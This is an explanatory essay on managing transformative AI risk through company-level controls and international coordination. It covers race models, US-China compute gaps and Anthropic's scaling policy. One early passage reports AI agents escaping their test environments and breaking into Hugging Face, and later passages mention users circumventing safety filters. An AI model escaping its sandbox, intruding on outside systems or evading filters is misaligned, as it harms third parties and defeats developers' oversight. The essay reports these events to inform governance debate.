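# Global coordination and organisation-level control as ways to manage the risks of transformative AI

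## The actors, the risks and the scales of control

Transformative AI is AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly faster. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and the results will affect people everywhere. Ideas for managing the risks differ mainly in who should act. Under organisation-level control, a company makes and enforces its own safety decisions. It tests its models, guards them against theft and sometimes holds back a release. Under global coordination, states, including rivals, agree on joint limits, standards or checks. National laws and agreements between companies fall between these two approaches.

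The word "transformative" describes an effect without specifying what kind of system would cause it, whereas most related terms describe an ability. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists a dozen of them, including "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei uses the term "powerful AI", which he likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thinks another year or two of the current trend would probably produce it. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he has a commercial stake in how governments respond.

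### The risks

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Small cases have already happened. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments over the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

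Misuse is the use of AI to carry out attacks, especially cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons. Amodei considers the cyber danger already present, citing Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model as evidence, and believes biological risks may soon follow.

Concentration of power is the risk that a small group, in a company or a government, uses AI to escape the usual checks on its power. Amodei's examples are an automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse, and surveillance software that could infer the private life of every citizen. This risk complicates efforts to manage the other two, because a government with the power to stop any dangerous AI project could also abuse AI itself.

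Much of this harm would be an externality, falling on people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's decision to run its tests. According to Parrack, OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems, would leave less time to deal with these problems.

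### "Super intelligence" in American documents

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that requires executive departments to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The new term refers to the same technology, since the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which includes spam filters.

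Researchers and companies mostly reserve "superintelligence", one word, for AI far beyond human ability. Senator Bernie Sanders uses it in this sense when he calls on Congress to ban superintelligence. The same week's news can also include corporate compliance guidance from the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force, which uses the term for AI in general.

Usage is also uneven within the government. Giella found a State Department page that describes a supply-chain initiative as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that Trump's order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. However, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to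 call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

### Who can build frontier models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In late 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with GPT, and Google DeepMind with Gemini. Other large American firms, including Meta and Amazon, are behind them. The best-placed Chinese developer is Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek is another Chinese developer, and Huawei designs China's leading AI chips.

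The leading American developers sell access to their best models but keep the trained parameters, or weights, private. Moonshot publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run its models. The gap between such open-weight models and closed ones matters for control because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

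The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi trailed by 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and its lag will keep growing by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Several flagship open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score in private before they release anything, so the true lag between developers could be longer.

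Other measures give somewhat different answers:

- The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can finish.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train, deliberately or by accident, on questions that anyone can read.
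- In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By that count the gap had almost closed.

All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States. Dan Wang compares the two countries directly in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) and puts the American companies' lead at six to nine months. Taken together, the estimates suggest a lead of three to nine months, with the private tests pointing to the upper half of that range. None of these figures specifically measures dangerous abilities, and a model could match a rival's overall score while being much worse at biology, for example.

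### The gap in compute

The American lead is much larger in compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. The most concrete evidence comes from a single site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identifies the campus's cooling units in satellite images, estimates how much heat they could remove, and infers that the computers inside could draw up to 286 megawatts across four buildings. It then uses Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were likely in the racks.

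The chips in operation at Horinger are estimated to equal about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

The 7% figure compares two individual sites, so it is not a ratio between countries. Parrack puts the national ratio at about nine to one in favour of the United States, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap between the chipmakers is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. The national gap is presumably narrower because Chinese companies do not rely on Huawei alone.

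China can be only months behind with a seventh or a ninth of the compute partly because extra compute brings diminishing returns in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since researchers cannot run everything in parallel. Followers can also steal weights, learn a rival's methods or distil a stronger model, which means training their own on its outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

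Compute also limits how widely a company can offer a finished model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could then make commercial sense because other organisations could run the model on their own machines.

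### Four scales of control

| Scale | Main levers | Who stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company | Internal rules on testing, security and release | Rival developers; anyone running a stolen or downloaded copy |
| Companies together | Contracts, shared standards, public pacts | Companies that never sign, or that withdraw |
| One state | Laws, licences, export controls | Foreign governments, and developers with no business in the country |
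| States together | Treaties, joint standards, mutual checks | States that do not join |

A company usually sets out its internal rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. It may also bring in an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with ongoing access like an employee's. Such control can affect development. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in September 2026, and Parrack estimates that failed runs, pauses and the cancellation together delayed the company by weeks to months. Unilateral restraint means slowing down or adding safeguards whether or not rivals do the same.

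Companies can also act jointly. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed their own accord on the day of the renaming order. That month, the heads of several leading developers also called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows without stopping development.

A state, unlike a company, can compel those who would rather not take part. Amodei wants the United States to use that power over AI much as it does with aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for cyber risk, biological risk, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The government could block the release of a model that failed. The present administration leans against such requirements. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial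 Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, Trump credits the American lead partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

States can affect companies outside their borders more than the table suggests. American export controls do not legally bind Chinese developers, but Cottier and Bye name the controls as the reason Huawei trails Nvidia. A state that controls a scarce input can slow foreign companies without anyone's consent, but it cannot make them run safety tests.

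Treaties depend on the scales below them, because a treaty binds governments, which must then bind their own companies by law. Each government will also want verification, meaning ways to check that the others are keeping the agreement. *Advanced AI governance* sorts the proposals into new bilateral agreements, multilateral agreements, international institutions and shared research centres. It also lists actors that don't fit neatly into any of the four scales, such as standard-setting bodies, chip suppliers and the press.

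### Two positions

One school of thought holds that the outcome depends mainly on coordination above the level of the company. Developers would not bear most of the harm they might cause, and a careful company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. On this view, internal rules are worth having, but companies will not keep to them once they become expensive, so someone has to bind all the serious competitors at once. People who hold this view disagree about whether national law is enough. Some think a strong US law would cover most of the danger, since the leading companies are American, while others think only an agreement that includes China will work.

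The opposing school expects careful organisations and capable states to achieve most of the feasible reduction in risk. Developers know their systems best. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, an objection Amodei himself takes seriously. He also observes that Congress can take several years to act, while AI changes beyond recognition. Agreements between rival states presumably take even longer.

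Parrack's argument includes the most useful numbers for this side, although he is writing about American security and does not argue against treaties. If the United States has nine times China's compute, it could use twice as much compute as China on AI research and still have most of its capacity left for safety, security and ordinary use. It could then slow down without waiting for China. The argument depends on the compute lead lasting, and Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed or if China pooled its compute while American companies could not. He also calls a lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal it overnight, so the argument depends on secure laboratories too.

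Most writers combine the two positions but disagree about which should come first and how much weight each should get. In 2025, for example, Amodei's company, Anthropic, supported laws that required developers to do little more than disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wants binding national tests, and he accepts that harsher measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Parrack would start with one state controlling the pace of its own industry. Others would start with an international agreement because they fear that national restraint will not last without one.

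How the risk can be managed depends on whether the danger comes from the most capable model in the world or from any model above a fixed level of ability. If only the most capable model matters, a few companies and one or two governments can cover most of the risk. If any model above a fixed level matters, the time available to manage the risk is however long other developers take to reach that level. Claude Fable 5.1 received its score on Raschka's index at the start of September 2026, and by 4 November anyone with enough hardware could download a model that matched it.

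## The argument that no single actor can manage the risk

Suppose Anthropic had judged Claude Fable 5.1 too dangerous to release. Moonshot might still have published a model about as capable two months later, and nothing in Anthropic's safety framework could have prevented it. Cases like this lie behind the argument that no single actor can manage the risks of transformative AI. It has four premises:

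1. Harm from AI crosses company and national borders.
2. Each developer, and each state with developers of its own, gains from moving faster.
3. No company or government can bind all the others.
4. Most of the people at risk have no say in the decisions.

People who accept all four premises usually conclude that safety needs a joint arrangement above the level of a single company or state. The premises contain three separate arguments. The externality argument is that a developer will spend too little on safety if other people bear most of the harm. The race argument is that rivals push each other into risks that none of them wants. The legitimacy argument is that a few companies should not risk everyone's future without asking.

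Each of these problems can exist without the others. A monopolist with no rivals would still underspend on safety if outsiders bore the losses. Two companies that bore all their own losses could still race each other into a disaster. A single, extremely careful company would be deciding for billions of people who never chose it. The problems also need different remedies. Liability law might fix an externality without stopping a race. Merging all the developers would end the race but make the legitimacy problem worse.

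### How well the premises hold up

The claim that AI risks cross borders is the easiest to defend. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons why AI companies may do too little to protect outsiders. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to pin on one company. A large disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so a company has little financial reason to worry about the excess. Future generations cannot penalise today's companies. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) adds that failures can cascade, for example when a cyberattack sets off a market panic.

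Some harms don't fit this description. A biased credit model mostly hurts people in the country that uses it, and national law can deal with that. A catastrophe large enough to harm everyone would also harm the developer, which gives the developer a selfish reason to be cautious.

The gain from speed is uncertain. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. However, Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies often do better by entering a market late, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may even delay too long because they want to learn from their rivals' experiments. If a follower can catch up in three months, being first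 may not be worth much. It would be worth far more if recursive self-improvement let a small lead grow into a large one, as many developers seem to expect.

Neither companies nor states can bind each other without consent. Wilkinson and colleagues think the two leading powers are unlikely to bind themselves at present. The United States can regulate at home, so it sees little reason to accept international limits. China will not accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. This judgement reflects the politics of March 2026, which could change.

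The legitimacy argument rests on a principle from democratic theory, that people should have some say in decisions that put them at serious risk. They mostly have no say in frontier AI, where a handful of company boards decide what to train and perhaps two governments could overrule them. Most developing countries have no frontier AI of their own and depend on American or Chinese technology, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, so they tend to put access ahead of regulation. Christian Ryan, who works at Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* "as a foreign national" and called an American-backed effort existential for the free world's liberties and everyone's prosperity.

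This argument would hold even if the risk were small and nobody were racing, but it supports less than its advocates sometimes want. States make many decisions that affect foreigners, such as setting interest rates, without giving them a vote. A treaty between the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier development and still leave out most of humanity. A larger body would include governments that do not represent their own people. Delay also harms people who had no say, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that faster AI research would have found.

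### A model of the race

Nearly every later model of the AI race cites Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their set-up is simple:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
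- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The parameter μ reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, the outcome of the race depends mostly on skill, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

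Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They look for it under three assumptions about what the teams know.

**Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

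**When each team knows only its own capability**, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they need it most.

When everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can therefore deter a challenge as long as s is at most Δ/e.

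The table applies their formulas to the case μ = 1.5 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Lower enmity never raises the risk.

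Surprisingly, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* are safest when they don't know where they stand in the race, since a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners. I would not put much weight on this finding for policy, because later models with different assumptions produce different results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds public information less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead in performance is close to decisive. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they know to reward a careful rival.

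### A worked example

A smaller example, with illustrative numbers, shows how the incentives change with the stakes. Two AI labs compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or hasty. If there is a catastrophe, each lab loses L, whichever of them caused it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if a hasty lab wins and 2% if a careful lab wins. A hasty lab beats a careful one 90% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

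If one lab is hasty and the other careful, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. Each lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of catastrophe times L. For simplicity, the winner gets its prize even if a catastrophe follows.

| A lab's own choice and its rival's | Payoff | L = 200 | L = 2,000 | L = 6,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, rival careful | 50 − 0.02L | 46 | 10 | −70 |
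| Hasty, rival careful | 90 − 0.092L | 71.6 | −94 | −462 |
| Careful, rival hasty | 10 − 0.092L | −8.4 | −174 | −542 |
| Hasty, rival hasty | 50 − 0.10L | 30 | −150 | −550 |

At L = 200, haste is the dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for a lab whatever its rival does. A hasty lab gets 71.6 rather than 46 if its rival is careful, and 30 rather than −8.4 if its rival is hasty. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both labs choose haste and get 30 each, though both would prefer the 46 they would get from mutual care.

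At L = 2,000, each lab does best by matching its rival. If the rival is careful, care yields 10 and haste yields −94. If the rival is hasty, haste yields −150 and care yields −174. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which either mutual care or mutual haste is stable once both labs expect it.

At L = 6,000, care is the better choice whether the rival is careful or hasty. Setting the payoffs equal gives the values of L above which care is better, which are about 556 against a careful rival (where 0.072L = 40) and 5,000 against a hasty one (where 0.008L = 40).

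The labs' beliefs about L therefore determine what they need from others. If they put L below 556, promises will not hold and someone has to enforce care, which a penalty of 40 on haste would achieve. Between 556 and 5,000, each lab needs only good evidence that the other is being careful. Above 5,000, they need neither enforcement nor evidence. The labs can also disagree about L, and one that puts it at 200 will be hasty even if its rival puts it at 2,000.

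How confident a lab must be that its rival will be careful also depends on L. Askell and colleagues use the standard condition that a company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating exceeds its expected payoff from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. In the example, when L = 2,000, a lab should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 19% likely to be careful. The threshold rises to 50% when L = 1,000 and to about 92% when L = 600.

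Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust in the other side, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from being the only one to cooperate, a small gain from being the only one to defect, and a large loss when everyone defects. Raising L helps with the last two but increases the loss from being the only careful lab. They also note that one-off games like this understate the chance of cooperation, since real companies interact repeatedly and can respond to a rival's rushing by rushing too. Repeated interaction should help less if the race is short or has a decisive finish.

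None of these calculations includes losses to outsiders. Suppose the rest of the world would also lose 1,000,000 in a catastrophe. At L = 200, moving from mutual care to mutual haste lowers each lab's payoff by 16, but it raises everyone else's expected loss by 80,000 because the risk rises by 8 percentage points. Above L = 2,500, even mutual care has a negative payoff, so both labs would be better off if neither built the system, an option the table omits.

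### What the labs and states might believe

*Pacing the Frontier* was partly meant to provide assurance. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, adds the option of not building. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from losing control of the AI, and q the probability of losing control. The expected value of building alone is (1 − q)W − qD, compared with 0 if nobody builds. A side therefore gains by building alone only if q is below W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly given probabilities of at least 10%, so by their own estimates they may be in an assurance game. A commenter replied that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing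 might value winning much more highly. If W equals D, the threshold rises to 50%.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) takes a similar view of the contest between states, describing it as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. In this model, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived drawbacks of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first, although both countries may still accelerate.

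Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a large shared loss will not restrain competitors. He models a race already under way, in which each side decides when to deploy and the loser gets roughly nothing. Each side loses the same amount in a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss lowers the payoffs from going first and going second equally and doesn't affect the choice between them. Tan concludes that even large accidents short of extinction would not slow the race. Wilkinson and colleagues, by contrast, expect a crisis to be the most likely opportunity for an agreement.

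Suppose that, in the worked example, a careful winner were just as dangerous as a hasty one, at 10%. Haste would then be worth exactly 40 more than care against either kind of rival, at any value of L. Tan's result therefore depends on whether one side's caution lowers the total risk or merely changes who causes the disaster. Caution presumably lowers the risk if it allows time for testing, but it does much less if a rival deploys an equally dangerous system a month later. Tan proposes making the developer privately liable for the damage and sharing the winner's prize, because both remedies treat the leader and the follower differently.

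### How much of the danger comes from the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the race from the effect of the risk that labs impose on others. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger it creates. Gan then compares this race with a rule that sets the same share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff.

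In Gan's model, racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap if Gan removes it first, but the share depends on the order in which the two forces are removed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

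The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The 75% is a judgement, not a measurement, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. This builds some of the contest's importance into the model.

Gan counts only the labs' own stakes, so a rule that is ideal for the labs may still allow development that is too fast for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also leave out the stakes of outsiders, and note that firms would find restraint easier if they counted social losses. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research,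 and it would end both firms' profits.

The model has three zones much like those in the worked example. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing (keeping level with safety research) is. In between, both are possible. Pacing is worth more to both firms than racing when the effective rate of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If profits grew by 30% a year under racing and 10% under pacing, firms that care only about profit would prefer pacing only if the rate of disaster were above 20% a year, which is very high.

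Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that as more firms enter, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it might as well try to win. This is close to Tan's cancellation. It could also explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it.

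### When safety research raises the risk

Better safety methods do not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology before they know how to control it. Making the most dangerous version safer lowers the chance of disaster each time a state deploys it, but it can also tempt states that were holding back to deploy it. This reaction, known as risk compensation, can outweigh the direct benefit.

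In the two-lab example, suppose L = 2,000 and both labs are careful, so the risk of catastrophe is 2%. A research advance then cuts the risk posed by a hasty winner from 10% to 4%. If only one lab is hasty, the risk is now 3.8%, and that lab's payoff is 90 − 76 = 14, more than the 10 it gets when both are careful. Haste is now the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both labs switch to it and the risk doubles to 4%.

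At L = 200, the same advance lowers the risk from 10% to 4%, because both labs were already hasty. Research that brought the hasty risk below 2% would also make everyone safer. But a moderate improvement can increase the risk if it arrives while developers are holding back out of fear.

### Whose effort counts

Safety from AI catastrophe is a public good, since people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global public goods by whose effort determines the result. A best-shot good depends only on the single best effort, as when one country deflects an asteroid. A weakest-link good depends on the least effort, as with smallpox eradication, which had to succeed in every country. A summed good depends on the total of all contributions, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

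AI safety includes public goods of all these kinds. A reliable method for keeping AI under control would be close to a best-shot good, since one lab could discover it and publish it for everyone, though the others would still have to use it. Keeping dangerous weights from spreading is a weakest-link good, because one leak or open release is enough to release them. In Gan's model, the danger from development speed is closer to a summed good, because each lab adds its own share.

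In the worked example, care is nearly a weakest-link good. The risk is 10% when both labs are hasty, and it falls only to 9.2% if one becomes careful, but to 2% if both do. Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

The claim that no single actor can manage the risk is therefore too broad. One well-funded lab or government could supply most of the research. But no lab can prevent every dangerous release on its own, and a state can do so only while every developer capable of such a release is within its reach.

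### Leads, followers and talk of a race

A leader that is far enough ahead may be able to develop AI carefully without coordinating with its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this, since the leader's safety in its model equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/e), and reaches its maximum once the lead is as large as the enmity. However, the leader must be that far ahead of its nearest rival. A lead over China does not protect any one of the three leading American labs from competition with the other two. Such a lead is more useful to the US government, which could slow all three labs at once.

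A lead can also make the follower more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that a follower will gamble on winning by cutting corners if it is highly hostile to the leader and not far behind. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up. By their account, a lead of a few months between bitter rivals may be the most dangerous.

Another objection is that rivals may follow a careful leader instead of overtaking it. Some companies hope for such a "race to the top". In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution should cause its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, labs also slow down in response, but they only partly match the leader's slowdown.

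There is also a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised that player's risk of a setback. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be safer when the maximum risk was higher and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Further analysis of 338 participants found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so, and when they were falling behind.

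This suggests that care can spread between rivals just as haste can. It is weak evidence about AI companies, because the researchers found the pattern after their planned tests had failed and each player risked only their own winnings. Rivals can also match each other's care only if they can see it. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until release, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

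Talk of a race may also help create one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this concern in 2018, and Ó hÉigeartaigh titled a 2026 chapter on race rhetoric "The most dangerous fiction". Askell and colleagues similarly note that their own method of treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions the claim that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure.

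Rhetoric matters most in the assurance game. At L = 1,000, a lab should be careful if it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will be careful. If a year of speeches about an unstoppable race lowers that estimate to 40%, the lab should be hasty. At L = 200, haste is the better choice whatever the lab believes about its rival, so changing the rhetoric alone would not help.

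## What a company can control by itself

A frontier developer cannot make its rivals careful, but it can test its own models during training, limit what the released versions will do, guard the weights against theft, and hold a model back. It can also give its board the power to step in. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) was the first published attempt to turn these measures into written rules. Anthropic has since rewritten it several times, and the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

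### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make most of the decisions under it. They judge whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release should go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors, normally hear about these decisions afterwards.

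From October 2024 Anthropic had to run a full round of tests each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute.) The six-month interval had previously been three, but Anthropic found that such frequent rounds left too little time for thorough testing. The current policy replaces this schedule with a Risk Report on Anthropic's models, published every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. In-house experts assess the risks, and the Trust can demand an outside review. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic in public but cannot stop a model.

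At release, the main safeguards are automatic filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also vets users who need an exemption and pays outsiders to find ways around the filters. The chief executive and the officer decide whether all this is enough. But the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the dangers that other AI systems already pose.

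How secure a model's weights are depends partly on who is trying to steal them. In May 2025, the month it activated its current security standard, Anthropic narrowed the threats the standard covers to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the filters than from the few employees able to steal a model. The officer oversees the resources for this work, but nobody in the company can order the highest level of protection. The research organisation RAND considers its own top standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, currently impossible to meet.

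Of the steps a company can take by itself, withholding a model probably sets it back the most. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

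Anthropic may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and its shares rose about 7% when trading opened. Investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one morning's price is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

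Anthropic's chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The people whom the policy constrains most therefore also draft its amendments. Staff provide another check, since at least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report and anyone can report a breach anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

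### The if-then design

The 2023 policy consisted of conditional commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. If it could not introduce them in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

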